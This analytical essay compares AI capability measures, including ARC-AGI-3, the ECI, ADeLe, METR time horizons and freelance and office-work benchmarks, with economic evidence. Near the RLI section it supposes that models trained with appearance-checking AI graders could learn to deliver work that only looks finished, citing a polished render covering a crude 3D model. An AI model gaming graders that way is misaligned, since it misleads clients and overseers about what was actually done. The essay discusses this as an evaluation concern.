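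| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | 62.7% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |

The March result is the best evidence here of how well models perform on an unfamiliar test. Leading models with high scores on dozens of benchmarks all scored close to zero on a test that people can complete. Because the scores were all so low, the result provides little evidence about whether the index ranks models correctly.

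Analyzing earlier benchmark scores could not have revealed this weakness. The ADeLe Team, researchers who propose an alternative to factor analysis, point out that if every model in a generation lacks an ability, that ability creates no differences between their scores. Such an ability therefore cannot appear as a factor.

The rise in scores after March has two possible explanations. One is that general capability had been growing all along and became high enough for models to handle environments they had never seen. Memorised solutions are unlikely to explain the rise, because the verified scores come from a semi-private set of environments. The other explanation is that ARC-AGI-3 stopped being unfamiliar when it was published. Developers could then build similar environments for practice, and higher scores would partly reflect that practice.

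The ECI's curve allows a rough comparison. The rise from 0.50% to 62.7% is 5.8 logits, and the highest ECI value increases by about 14 points a year, or seven in six months. To produce that rise from seven points, the test would need a slope of 0.83, about four times the original ARC-AGI's 0.21. With ARC-AGI's slope, the score would have risen only from 0.5% to about 2%. Logits exaggerate differences between scores near zero, but even from a starting score of 5%, the slope would have to be about 0.5.

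Ordinary growth in the index therefore does not explain the rise unless the environments are unusually similar in difficulty. They could be, if they all depend on the same skill in exploring, because a model that gained this skill would go from failing nearly all of them to succeeding in nearly all of them. If they aren't, the models must have gained something specific to this kind of test.

The software around the model also made a large difference. GPT-6 Astra got both of its scores on the same day. The Provider Adapter harness added 37 points by using features OpenAI designed to manage the model's context, the text available to it as it works. ARC Prize uses the lower score to compare the model with others, but a user who can run it with the harness may care more about the higher one.

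A new set of environments with a different design could help decide between the readings. If the models that do well on ARC-AGI-3 also did well on them at the first attempt, practice with the known format would be a poor explanation for their scores.

An unfamiliar test can still be a poor guide to usefulness. In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) compared scores on the first two ARC-AGI tests with LMArena, which ranks models by people's preferences between answers, and found that the two rankings differed considerably. Preference is a questionable standard too, since people may prefer a fluent answer to a correct one. More usefully, they define a model as general to the extent that it does well on average over the tasks it may face, whether or not a single ability is responsible. By that definition, the ECI measures generality only as far as its benchmarks resemble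 those tasks.

### Several abilities instead of one

An average doesn't show which tasks a model fails. Dhar and colleagues give the example of two models with the same average, where one fails only the hardest tasks and the other fails only trivial ones. A manager could safely give easy work to the first but not to the second.

To keep more of this information, one extension of the ECI rates each model on four abilities: fluid intelligence (mostly visual puzzles), scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and skill on older question-answering tests. It also adds human test-takers, from average people to committees of experts. Most people find ARC-AGI puzzles easy and score near chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the reverse, so no single scale can reproduce both orders of difficulty.

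By this analysis, the leading models in late summer 2026 were above every human group in science. On the puzzles they had probably passed average people but not experts, and on agentic tasks they were about level with a skilled generalist. So "models have reached expert level" can be true for one group of tests and false for another, even if a single factor explains most of the differences between models.

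Four abilities predicted left-out scores much better than one ability did. But only 6% of the possible scores were available, and the analysis gave a stable set of abilities only with extra assumptions, for example that experts are at least as good as average people at everything. Even then, four of ten runs placed the human groups differently. The left-out scores also came from known benchmarks, so the result helps check the number of abilities but is only weak evidence about anything outside the battery.

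ADeLe (AI evaluation with Demand Levels) goes further and predicts success on individual questions. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) describe the method's four steps in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*.

1. Experts write a rubric for each of 18 demands, such as logical reasoning, attention or knowledge of the natural sciences. Each rubric has levels from 0 to 5 and above.
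2. GPT-4o applies the rubrics to every question. In a sample, its ratings agreed well with those of five people.
3. Each model answers the questions. Its ability on a scale is the level at which it succeeds about half the time.
4. A random forest learns to predict from a question's demand levels whether a given model will answer correctly.

Zhou and colleagues applied this to 15 models and 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. Like Desai and colleagues, they measured how well the predictions separate successes from failures by the chance that a correct answer gets a higher prediction than a wrong one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The calibration error is the average gap between predicted and actual success rates.

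| Questions to predict | Separation of successes from failures | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| New questions from known tasks | 0.84 | 0.01 |
| Tasks left out of the training data | 0.81 | 0.02 |
| Whole benchmarks left out | 0.75 | 0.04 |

Zhou and colleagues also trained a language model to predict success from the text of the question. It did about as well on known tasks, but its accuracy fell faster as the questions became less familiar. In the last row of the table, which is the closest to an outside check, the advantage over guessing shrinks by about a quarter (from 0.34 to 0.25), but the predicted success rates are still within about four percentage points of the actual rates on average. ADeLe can therefore estimate a model's success rate on a new test before any model has taken it, which the ECI cannot do without knowing the test's difficulty.

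Microsoft advertises that *ADeLe* is about 88% accurate on new tasks. That figure seems to be GPT-4o's separation score of 0.882, which is not an accuracy and applies to new questions from known tasks. The score for unseen tasks is 0.851.

A benchmark's topic alone is a poor guide to how well a model will do on it. One small DeepSeek model in the study scored 90.5% on GSM8K and 13.3% on the hard part of OlymMATH. Both benchmarks test mathematics, but the OlymMATH problems require more reasoning.

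ADeLe's results are limited evidence about real work. All 20 benchmarks consist of text questions, and none of the questions resembles a project with files, software and a client. The newest models in the study are from the generation of OpenAI's o1, and the battery has very few questions at the highest levels.

### METR's time horizons

METR measures how long a task can be, in the time a skilled person needs, before a model's success rate drops to half. Ho and colleagues tested how well their capability score, the forerunner of the ECI, predicts this time horizon. They fitted a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the horizon on a random 60% of the models and checked it on the other 40%. The line had an R² of 0.85. Written as a formula, it is

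time horizon = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

with the horizon in minutes and C on Ho and colleagues' original scale. GPT-4 has a C of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, which gives about 4 minutes and 3 hours. METR (2026), in *Time Horizon 1.1*, measured 3.5 minutes and 3.6 hours.

Combining many benchmarks helped. Only 18 of the 38 benchmarks had enough models in common with METR's data for a comparison, and their median R² was 0.62. GPQA Diamond reached 0.75 and FrontierMath 0.97, though FrontierMath had only about ten models. SWE-bench Verified had a negative R², meaning its predictions were worse than guessing the average. This is surprising because many of METR's tasks involve software, and it is a reason not to rely on a single benchmark even for work in its own field.

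The capability score does not use METR's data, and several models have METR results, so this check meets two of the three conditions. The third is doubtful, because developers train heavily on software tasks. The result also covers models from several years, and both capability and time horizons rise steadily with release date. An R² of 0.85 corresponds to a correlation of 0.92. If both measures correlated at 0.9 with release date, the correlation among models of the same age would be about 0.59. The index would then distinguish this year's models well from those of three years ago, but rank this year's models only moderately well.

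It is also unclear how far time horizons apply outside software. The measure assumes that tasks which take people longer are harder for models. But on freelance projects in design, video, architecture and other fields, models succeed no less often when the work took professionals longer. They can finish in minutes some digital art and coding tasks that would take a person hours, yet they fail at transcribing music, which a skilled professional does quickly.

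### Freelance projects

Those projects come from the Remote Labor Index (RLI), developed by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, which comes closest to measuring what clients pay for. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the index's 240 projects are worth $144,000, an average of $600 each. Typical projects include a 60-second animated advertisement to go with a recorded voiceover, and a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. People compare the AI's work on each project with that of the professional who did the job. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good.

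When *Remote Labor Index* (2025) introduced the test, no system reached 3%. The table gives the rates from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* and the project counts calculated from those rates.

| System | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.25% | 3 |
| Grok 4 | 2.08% | 5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.50% | 6 |
| Manus 1.6 Max | 2.92% | 7 |
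| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.17% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |

The ranking broadly agrees with the ECI. Claude Fable 5 is first on both, and the three newest models are ahead of all the others. The two measures agree less well on closer comparisons. GPT-5.5 Pro, a variant of GPT-5.5, is within a point of Fable 5 on the ECI, but Fable 5 completed two and a half times as many projects as GPT-5.5. Gemini 3 Pro completed the fewest projects, behind the older Grok 4, despite its results on the nineteen benchmarks in Google's launch table. Differences of two or three projects could be chance, so the order among the weakest systems means little, but the gap between Fable 5 and the next model is too large to dismiss as chance.

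The conditions also differed between models. The three newest models worked with better software, including a second agent that criticised each draft until it accepted the draft or the budget ran out. Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project, while the other models had $50, because its tokens cost more.

Progress on these projects has been about as fast as the index predicts. The best rate rose from 2.5% to 15.8% in about eight months, or by 2.0 logits. The frontier of the ECI rises by about nine points in that time, which implies a slope of 0.21 logits per point, the same as ARC-AGI's. That calculation attributes the whole gain to the models, although some of it came from better software. Even so, if the capability showed up only on tests, the share of projects finished should not have risen sixfold within a year.

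The model at the top of the index still failed to match the professional on 84% of the projects. Fable 5's ring design, for instance, looked much better than those of earlier models, but on close inspection the prongs around the stone were crude. An automation rate understates how useful a model can be, since an unfinished draft counts as a failure even if it would save a designer half a day. A second professional would probably not match the first on every project either, so 100% is too strict a standard for human performance.

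To automate the judging, the Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that opens the files and inspects them as a client would, then adjusted it until it agreed with people about four earlier systems. The judge put the models in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but it was too lenient. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with the 6.25% that people passed, and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.33%. A company could have used this judge to choose a model well, but would have handed over far too many projects if it had relied on the judge's pass rates.

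GPT-5.5's bathroom project shows how such an error can arise. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but the actual 3D model was crude and untextured. A grader has to open the 3D file in the right program to catch this, and AI graders are weak at operating such programs for the same reasons that AI workers are. If developers train with such graders, models could learn to produce work that only looks finished. This would raise scores wherever the grader checks only appearance, and it is close to what Sutskever described.

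### Tests of office work

Other tests of paid work use shorter and clearer tasks, and their rankings are closer to those of ordinary benchmarks. In Zhu's held-out test, the average of a configuration's other scores predicted 77% of the variance on four such tests, including GDPval. So replacing the answer key with human judgement, as in GDPval, does not by itself produce a very different ranking.

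Artificial Analysis (2026) tested models on 657 tasks in simulated business applications such as Gmail, Slack and Salesforce. Claude Fable 5 completed 48.6% of the objectives without breaking a rule, compared with 48.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 42.1% for GPT-5.5. The three models ranked in the same order on the freelance projects, but Fable 5's success rate there was nearly twice that of Opus 4.8 rather than practically equal to it. Whether the more expensive model seems worth the money therefore depends on which test a buyer looks at.

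Newer models are closer still on Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, which has 122 public tasks from professional workflows. Gemini 4 Carbon passed 45.9%, Claude Opus 5.5 43.4% and GPT-6 Astra 42.6%. The top and bottom scores are four tasks apart, well within chance, so the results do not show which model is best. They are more informative about absolute performance, since GPT-6 Astra, which reached 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with OpenAI's features, failed more than half of these workflows.

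In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed the RLI, GDPval and a third test, APEX-Agents, for Epoch AI. They expect progress on all three to accompany real usefulness. But the tasks are well defined and mostly self-contained. Someone has already found out what the client wants, collected the files and decided that the job is worth doing, so high scores would not mean that AI could do all the work of a digital profession.

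### Slow adoption as an explanation

Sutskever was puzzled that models do well on hard tests while their economic impact lags. A common reply is that the skills are real but companies have been slow to use them. Firms have to buy the software, change how they work and decide who is responsible for mistakes, and delays in these steps don't show whether a model can do the work.

Slow adoption cannot explain the freelance results. In the RLI, the agent receives the whole brief and all the files, has up to 24 hours and can use more than 30 professional programs. Nobody has to persuade a manager or change a procedure, yet the best model still fell short on five projects out of six. Slow adoption also cannot explain Sutskever's own example, in which a model asked to fix a bug keeps bringing back an earlier one, because the user has already adopted the model.

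Economic statistics are much harder to interpret. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's article *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* Downloads did not rise correspondingly. Much of the additional code may not be worth releasing, which would support the charge that the models' skills are narrow. Alternatively, writing code may never have been the main obstacle to releasing software.

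A simple calculation shows that the second explanation alone can account for the gap between activity and releases. Suppose that writing code takes 36% of the work behind a release, and design, review, testing and coordination take the other 64%. If AI makes the coding 2.8 times as fast and changes nothing else, the total time falls to 0.64 + 0.36/2.8, or 77% of what it was. Developers can then make 30% more releases, even if every line of the new code is as good as before. The 36% is invented to fit, but it isn't implausible.

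However, the calculation does not rule out a lack of skill in the models. If they were as capable as their benchmark scores suggest, they should also be able to speed up much of the review and testing. When this work still takes as long, the obstacle may be adoption, because companies do not let the models do it, or skill, because the models do it without saving time. Demirer and colleagues' totals do not separate these two explanations. The totals also cover developers rather than individual models, so they cannot show whether models with higher index values lead to more releases.

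Demand for human work is similarly ambiguous evidence. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, found that AI-related projects have larger budgets and take more hours. Clients may be paying people to do what the models cannot, or they may be starting projects that were too expensive before. To tell these apart, a researcher would have to follow the same kind of project as clients move from weaker to stronger models, and record how much of each project a person still had to redo.
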